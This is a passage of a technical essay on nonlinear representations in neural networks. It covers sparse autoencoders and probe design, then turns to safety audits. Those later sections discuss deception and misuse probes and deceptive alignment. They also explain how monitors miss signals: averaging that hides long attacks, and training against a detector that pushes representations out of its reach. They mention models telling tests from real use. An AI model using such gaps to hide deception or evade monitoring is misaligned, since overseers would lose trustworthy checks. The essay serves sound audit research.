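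Automated labelling can catch part of this. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses a procedure in which a language model writes an explanation from the latent's strongest examples, then predicts from that explanation alone whether the latent is active on other texts. The test texts include seven examples from each tenth of the strength range and 50 on which the latent is inactive. The explanation "starts with c" would score about 63 out of 120, barely more than half. But "c is present" would score 120, because the model has to predict only whether the latent is active, not what its strength means.

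### The part that SAEs fail to rebuild

An SAE's error is the activation vector minus its reconstruction. Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict this error from the activation vector in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The regressions explained about half of the variance of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. They explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

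The linearly predictable half of SAE error suggests that SAEs are missing whole linear subspaces. In the middle layers, this half shrank as SAEs of the same sparsity grew wider, while the unpredictable part stayed about constant. Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable part nonlinear error and argue that wider SAEs might never remove it.

Nonlinear error is the part of an SAE's error, h − SAE(h), that a linear regression on h cannot predict. Since h is a linear function of itself, this part must come from SAE(h). It is the part of the SAE's output that is not a linear function of its input, with the sign reversed, so it does not measure whether the code is nonlinear. An SAE can produce it from a linear feature. If a feature has strengths of 0, 0.1 and 1 on three inputs and the SAE ignores anything below 0.2, it outputs 0, 0 and 1, and no straight line fits these points. In the onion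 example, the code is nonlinear, but the SAE has neither linear nor nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, which left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part. Latents from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable than those from the linear part. Each part accounted for a share of the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. A slower, more careful search for the best latent strengths, using the same dictionary, cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged.

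Another of their tests is more informative about onion codes. If an activation vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a linear probe should predict its squared length, and for whole activation vectors it did so almost perfectly. An ideal onion code fails this test completely when all sequences have the same length. Repeated tokens raise the squared length, from 1.19 for (a, b, c, d) to 1.99 for (a, a, b, c), but the coefficients always add up to 1.624 and the code treats all symbols alike, so the probe explains none of the variation. The near-perfect prediction is therefore some evidence that onion codes don't dominate these models' activations, though a short onion-coded list at a small scale would have little effect on it.

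### SAEs on data with known structure

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and some far from it. A latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a straight boundary, as is a latent in a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each latent. Such latents can isolate an outer cluster but not an inner one surrounded by others.

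They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of a concept's points that activate the latent with the share of activating points that belong to the concept. Both kinds of SAE reached 1 on the outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on the inner one. A latent active on three equally large clusters would score exactly 0.5, and these SAEs did give three of the clusters similar codes. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest strengths, did rather poorly on both clusters.

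Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, which compares an activation vector with learned points instead of directions. It computes the squared distance to each point, multiplies it by −λ and converts the results into strengths that add up to 1, most of them zero. In the earlier band example, "nothing", concept A and concept B lie at 0, 1 and 2. If SpaDE has a point at each and λ = 1, an input at 1 gets strengths (0, 1, 0), so A has its own latent. An input at 1.2 gets (0, 0.8, 0.2). On the clusters, SpaDE scored 1 for both concepts.

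However, SpaDE can split one concept into several, as it did in the cluster experiment. Hindupur and colleagues cite onion features as a reason for such a tool, but they tested it only on concepts that never occur together, whereas the tokens of an onion code do. With 30 symbols, there are 810,000 sequences of length four, each with its own state. Giving SpaDE a point for each sequence would make it a lookup table, and with fewer points, the points' strengths would mix unrelated sequences.

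The SAE encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to peeling. It picks the direction with the largest projection, subtracts that projection and repeats on what is left. This helps when directions overlap. An absent symbol whose direction overlaps E(a) by 0.1 would have a projection of 0.1, larger than the 0.064 of a real fourth token, and subtracting a's contribution first removes this false signal.

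The procedure still doesn't decode an onion. On (a, b, c, c), it removes a with strength 1, b with strength 0.4, and then both c's together with strength 0.224. The order in which the SAE picks directions matches the order in which symbols first appeared, but repetitions show up only in the strengths.

Costa and colleagues tested their SAE on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Standard SAEs merged the children's directions with their parents', and an SAE designed for hierarchies distorted the relations between siblings. Their SAE recovered both levels when the directions overlapped little or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly. It also reconstructed the activations of four vision models better than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. They offer this as indirect evidence that it captures features a linear encoder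 misses, but the evidence is weak because a better encoder would also help with ordinary overlapping features.

Reconstruction error can rank methods in the wrong order. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) proves this for artificial data with a hidden factor that does not affect the correlations between pairs of inputs. Linear autoencoders and principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, both miss the factor. A small nonlinear autoencoder recovers it but has a higher reconstruction error.

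An SAE can also fail when every feature is linear. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) considered only linear features and found that SAEs learn incorrect ones when the number of active latents is set wrongly. Simple correlations between features were enough to cause this. An SAE that seems to work can also mislead. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided a single circular feature into arcs, one latent per arc. A researcher counting latents in the largest SAE would find 24 features instead of one, and the paper warns that SAEs may split features this way at the expense of representing rarer ones.

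### Choosing a nonlinear probe

A supervised probe avoids some of these problems, because the researcher chooses what to look for. An MLP probe, the usual nonlinear choice, failed on the small GRUs, and with enough neurons it can compute the answer on its own. A quadratic probe is more limited. It takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, their squares and their pairwise products, which is enough to detect XOR and concepts that differ only in norm.

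Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason to choose polynomial probes. They prove that if two language models always produce the same output scores, then under mild conditions an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift) connects the models' final hidden states. A probe that works on one model should then have a counterpart of the same kind on the other. They also require the probe to be shallow, meaning that the possible probes are all the weighted sums of a finite list of functions. The only families of probes that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the case of degree 1.

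For example, if a list contains h₁² but not h₁h₂, a rotation can turn h₁² into (h₁ + h₂)²/2, which contains the missing product. Adding sin(h₁) causes the same problem, because rescaling h₁ turns it into sin(2h₁), sin(3h₁) and so on without end.

The theorem is a weaker argument against MLP probes than it may seem. An MLP probe with a fixed number of neurons also still works after an affine change, because its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes these probes only because adding two of them takes more neurons, so they don't form a set of the required kind. The proof about identical outputs also covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may follow other rules.

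A full quadratic probe on a vector with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million weights for each label. Lee and Kondor therefore recommend a restricted version that multiplies two linear readouts and adds a third. It needs about 12,300 weights and keeps its form when the coordinates change.

In one experiment, probes had to detect whether a subject and a verb agree in number. Their inputs were 60 scores, produced by applying 30 linear probes for single-word properties to each of the two words. On Pythia-410M, a linear combination of these scores reached an AUROC of 0.755, a full quadratic 0.872 and a restricted quadratic 0.955. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one. The full quadratic had overfitted, scoring at least 0.995 on its training data.

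This demonstrates the probe well, but it doesn't show that the model stores agreement nonlinearly. Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences, so the model never processed the two words together. The probe did the multiplication, as in the XOR example in the first section.

Low-degree polynomials also work poorly on a deep onion. In the earlier proof with two symbols, the second token alternates between b and a at the four points x = −1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.4. A quadratic can change sign at most twice, so separating the two symbols takes a cubic such as x³ − x, which is positive exactly when the second token is a. The third token alternates across eight points and needs degree 7, and the ninth needs degree 511. For a state with 64 entries, a full polynomial of degree 7 has 1.3 billion coefficients.

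### Decoders and featurisers built for the code

The GRU decoder with feedback worked on the small networks where the one-pass probes failed. For an unfamiliar network, a decoder that copies how the network reads its own state is therefore a better first attempt than a probe with more neurons. But the decoder's success shows only that the information is present, not whether the code is linear, because the same decoder also did well on the large networks with linear codes.

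A featuriser does more, because it rewrites the activation vector as a list of variables that an experimenter can edit separately. For the onion code, Csordás and colleagues use the list of decoded token vectors and remainder that justified their onion intervention. (Their printed formula starts subtracting at the second token but starts adding at the first, which must be a slip.)

They compare this with an SAE and attribute a reconstruction loss to the decoding probe being only 98% accurate. But if the sums match, there is no such loss, because the featuriser later adds back whatever it subtracts. The state is reconstructed exactly even if the probe misidentifies every token. These errors matter when someone edits the list, because the edit then removes a token that was not there. Perfect reconstruction is therefore no better as evidence for a featuriser than for an SAE, and the relevant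 test is whether edits change the output as predicted.

A featuriser finds only the kind of code its designer assumed. This one assumes a fixed set of symbols and scales that follow a formula, so it would miss an interleaved code entirely. Its narrow form also makes it less suspect than a flexible alignment map.

### Signs of a hidden code

The best reason to search for a nonlinear code is that a model uses some information that no linear probe can find at any layer, even with sensible alternative labels. Csordás and colleagues faced this with their small GRUs, and looking at the gates gave them a hypothesis to test. The constellations in OLMo 7B may be a similar case.

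Checking an already trained SAE takes less work. In the toy model, a latent's strengths across many inputs would cluster around 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Repeated tokens add values in between, but in random six-token sequences, 92% of the symbols that appear do so only once. There is no reason to expect such clusters from an ordinary graded feature. In a trained network, noise and decay rates that differ between entries would blur the clusters, so their absence would prove little. The next step would be the scaling test for magnitude codes.

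Disagreement between SAEs is a more ambiguous sign of nonlinear features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) suggests that, if nonlinear features exist, SAEs with different random starting weights might linearize them differently. Latents that change between training runs would then be a place to look for nonlinear features, but SAEs could also disagree about linear features that overlap or occur together.

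## Nonlinear codes and safety audits

In a safety audit, evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping with cyberattacks. They mostly prompt the model and study its answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Some auditors therefore also read the model's activations, usually with a linear probe or an SAE. The possibility of a nonlinear code matters most when these tools find nothing.

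### A deception probe and a misuse probe

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes to detect deception in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For the main dataset, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to answer falsely. The probes read the activation vector at the last token of the answer. At the best layer, their AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model, while a classifier given only the words of the answers scored at most 0.56.

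Kumar also built a dataset of role-play that required deception and one of answers that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs. Probes trained on one kind of deception mostly failed on the others. These are the AUROC scores for the largest model:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
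| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 means the probe ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a dishonest one about 85% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, looked for harmful intent instead. Their probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on incoming prompts and flagged requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. They trained on short prompts and tested on several kinds of new data, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks buried in very long prompts full of computer code. The overall error in this table is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as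 a missed attack:

| Detector | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 2.95% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 2.04% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 0.7% |

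The attention probe passes each token's activation vector through a small MLP and then learns how much weight to give each token. The selected probe does the same within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window score.

### What a negative result licenses

When a linear probe fails, the auditor has found no linear trace of the feature, as labelled, at the layer tested and in the data used. The two studies show how much the probe's result depends on each of these conditions.

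The choice of layer made a large difference in Kumar's tests of writing style. When the 27-billion-parameter model was also told to write like a pirate, a poet or a robot, a probe trained on plain answers fell to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.485 over eight styles. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the new probe scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar attributed the drop entirely to narrow training data. But the second experiment also used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the same four styles, so most of the recovery did not depend on the added data. The change of layer may not be the only cause, because the 4-billion-parameter model's scores also rose between the two experiments.

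Labels do not always match the property an auditor cares about. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions, and the probes scored these examples as high as successful lies. Kumar accepts that the probes may detect the instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself. If so, they might miss a model that deceives people without being told to, which is the case that worries auditors most. The sign of a direction can also be unexpected. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, describes a probe made from a model's "Yes" and "No" answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?", whose designers reversed the intuitive direction because of their experimental results.

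Kramár and colleagues' first two rows show the effect of how a probe combines tokens. The linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed nearly every long attack, while the one that took the highest running average caught over 98% of them. Averaging hid a linear trace, so the misses aren't evidence that the model stores harmful intent nonlinearly in long prompts. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and harmful ones score 10. A 900,000-token prompt with 1,000 harmful tokens then averages −0.99, almost the same as a harmless prompt. The running-average probe caught more attacks, but it also flagged far more long harmless prompts than the averaging probe did.

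The size of the test set limits what a negative result can exclude. With 200 deceptive and 200 honest examples, a useless probe has an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of tests. If a model left a perfectly clear trace in only 5% of the deceptive examples, the AUROC would be about 0.525, well within that range.

A search through an SAE's latents finds a feature only if the dictionary contains a latent for it and someone has labelled that latent correctly. If an auditor finds no latent labelled "deception", the model may still represent deception. With a magnitude code, the latent that encodes the feature may be labelled as another concept.

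### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same property

Probes that differ only in their nonlinearity give a better idea of what linear probes miss. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained several kinds of probe to detect harmful prompts in four language models. All of them read the same activation vectors, averaged over the prompt's tokens. The main nonlinear probe starts from an ordinary linear probe and adds terms of degree 2 to 5:

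score = w₀ + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

There are 64 learned directions uₖᵣ for each degree k. Such a probe can in principle find a concept that occupies a band of values along one direction. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The validation prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the test prompts from a separate set:

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial gain, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial gain, test | MLP gain, test |
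|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 0.51 | 88.03 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 1.85 | 85.53 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 0.76 | 86.70 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 2.08 | 83.24 | 1.24 | 0.53 |

The polynomial probe's average gain over the linear probe was 1.3 points on validation data and 0.9 on test data, and for Qwen3 it almost disappeared. The linear probe lost 10 to 12 points from validation to test, so the change of data mattered about ten times as much as the choice of probe. Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains, of up to 10% in accuracy, for particular categories of harmful prompt on some models.

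Kumar also compared linear probes with an MLP probe and concluded that the deception signal has negligible nonlinear structure. Both kinds of probe scored at least 0.998 on instructed lies, so the MLP probe had almost no room to do better. The comparison would be more informative on the role-play and contradicted-belief transfers, where the linear probes failed.

Kumar also concludes that deception is not a single direction, which is only partly right. A logistic probe on the whole vector uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. Kumar's evidence was that a probe restricted to the direction in which the activations vary most scored 0.61 to 0.80, but that direction need not be the one that separates lies from honest answers. The failure to transfer is better evidence that no one direction works for every kind of deception.

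In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemma 2 9B using public datasets about ethics, truthfulness and news. The attention probe's median AUROC was about 0.98, and logistic regression from earlier work scored about 0.95. The gap was largest for everyday moral judgements (0.94 against 0.83) and very small for truthfulness (0.94 against 0.93). Training and test data came from the same source, so these results don't show whether the gain would hold on data from other sources. Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe scored only 0.81, which they attribute to a training setup designed for much larger probes. Since the two linear probes differed by 0.14, the nonlinear probe's gain of 0.03 is weak evidence of a nonlinear code.

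*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that safety information in Llama 3.1 8B is linearly separable. Probes on the model's final layer reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks of harmful content. But the probes had 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on the model's 4,096-entry vectors needs only 4,097, so they probably had a hidden layer. If so, their success doesn't establish linear separability.

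### How large the gap might be

Csordás and colleagues object to the assumption of linearity because much interpretability research aims to certify models as safe and to catch dangerous mechanisms before they do harm. They argue that this requires researchers to analyse models in an "unbiased and open-minded way". An audit that checks only linear codes could miss an unknown amount of what a model represents. They don't claim that this amount is large in practice, and accept that onion codes may not be a problem in bigger models.

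Some researchers suggest that assuming linear representations already causes problems. Oldfield and colleagues argue that robust monitors need more powerful alternatives to linear probes. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 behaviour datasets. Steering worked more reliably where examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Braun suggests that it fails elsewhere because the model often represents the behaviour nonlinearly. The experiments support the link between separation and reliability better than they support this explanation, because separation can also be poor when a dataset mixes several behaviours or the model barely represents the one in question.

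The defence of linear methods is that they work well on the properties people have tested. Later layers read the activation vector through weighted sums, so a code that the model can read easily is likely to be nearly linear. The small gains of nonlinear probes over linear ones fit this argument.

This defence of linear probes is strong for monitoring known harms, where auditors have labelled examples and can measure what a probe misses. The larger errors in these studies came from the choice of layer, the data and how the probe combined tokens, so an auditor with limited time should fix those before trying a more flexible probe. The defence is much weaker as support for a claim that a model has no hidden objective, because the comparisons cover properties that researchers could already name and elicit, and linear probes are more likely to find such properties.

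Information that a model reads easily can be hard to recover with a linear probe, as the onion code was in the small GRUs. A model could similarly use a hidden objective in one component and on few inputs, in which case training would put little pressure on the model to make that objective readable everywhere.

Many nonlinear codes would leave a weak linear trace. In the interleaved code with ten cells, the best threshold gets the hidden value right 55% of the time. With 100 test examples this is hard to distinguish from chance, but with 1,600 it is four standard errors above chance. An auditor should treat a small, repeatable score above chance as a reason to look further. Some codes, such as an XOR with all four combinations equally common, leave no linear trace.

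### Chance, compression and training pressure

The chance that a network learns a nonlinear code depends on what would cause it to. If two codes would serve the network equally well, which one it learns may depend on its random starting weights. An auditor could test for this by training several copies of a smaller model from different starting weights and checking whether the feature is linearly readable in only some of them.

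The effect of compression is more predictable, as with the onion code in the smallest GRUs. Retraining with different starting weights would not reveal such a code, but varying the network's size might. If a feature is linearly readable only in wider versions of a model, it would be a good candidate for a compressed code in the narrow one.

Training a model against a detector can favour whatever form of representation the detector fails to read, as earlier work reviewed by Kumar suggests. After such training, a clean result from that detector is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

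### What auditors can do

An auditor's report should name the probe family, layers, labels, data and method of combining tokens, and give the weakest signal the test could have detected. "Linear probes at all 62 layers, trained on instructed lies and tested on 400 new answers, scored between 0.44 and 0.56" is a better statement than "We found no sign of deception", which is too broad for any of the studies above. If the auditor also tried MLP or polynomial probes, the report should include their control scores, because a flexible enough probe can find a variable that the network doesn't use.

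An auditor can test whether an audit would find a nonlinear code by planting a known one. They use the code to add a harmless label to stored activation vectors, then give the vectors to colleagues who don't know the code. For example, the auditor could add a component to each vector in a random direction within a fixed plane, with length 1 for one label and 2 for the other, like the two shells that a linear probe failed to separate earlier. If the activations already vary in that plane with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis, even a quadratic probe given the plane would correctly rank a random pair of vectors, one with each label, only about 73% of the time. With lengths of 5 and 10, it would almost always be right. Repeating the test at several strengths shows how strong a code of this kind must be for the audit to detect it.

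This positive control is limited because finding one planted code doesn't show that the audit would find another kind, and a label added to stored activations has no effect on the model's behaviour. The GRUs with 64 entries offer a more realistic test, because they learned their code in training and depend on it. Linear and MLP probes would both have failed as audits of those networks. None of the audits described here included a control of this type.

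Auditors can also test whether a model uses information that their probes miss. To find out whether a model can tell a safety test from ordinary use, for example, they could write pairs of prompts that differ only in this respect and compare the model's answers. If the answers differ reliably while linear probes at every layer and token position stay at chance, the model must be using information in a form the probes can't detect. If the answers don't differ, a failed probe could mean that the model doesn't represent the distinction.

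A stricter version of this test deletes what linear probes find, but it takes many deletions. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. Using repeated removal, as *Refit the Probe* did, it found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried the distinction. If auditors removed all of these and the model's behaviour still depended on the distinction, a nonlinear copy would be one explanation. Another is that the model had recomputed the distinction from earlier tokens, so the deletion has to cover every position and layer.

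Boxo and colleagues' probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, whereas Kumar's were nearly perfect on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma. Small models therefore don't generally lack a linear trace of deception, though the two studies used different models and kinds of deception. Behavioural tests could help explain the difference by showing whether the 1.5-billion-parameter models can tell the misleading arguments from the honest ones at all.

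Combining internal and behavioural evidence is most useful when the two can fail on different prompts. Kramár and colleagues sent a prompt to a language model for a second check only when the probe's result was uncertain. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the combined error was lower than that of either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. But this helps only if the probe's result is uncertain on the prompts it misses. In the averaging example, the prompt with the hidden attack scored −0.99 and a harmless one −1, so the system would treat both as harmless. Sending on a random sample of the prompts that the probe classifies as safe would catch some of these failures and let auditors estimate how many remain.
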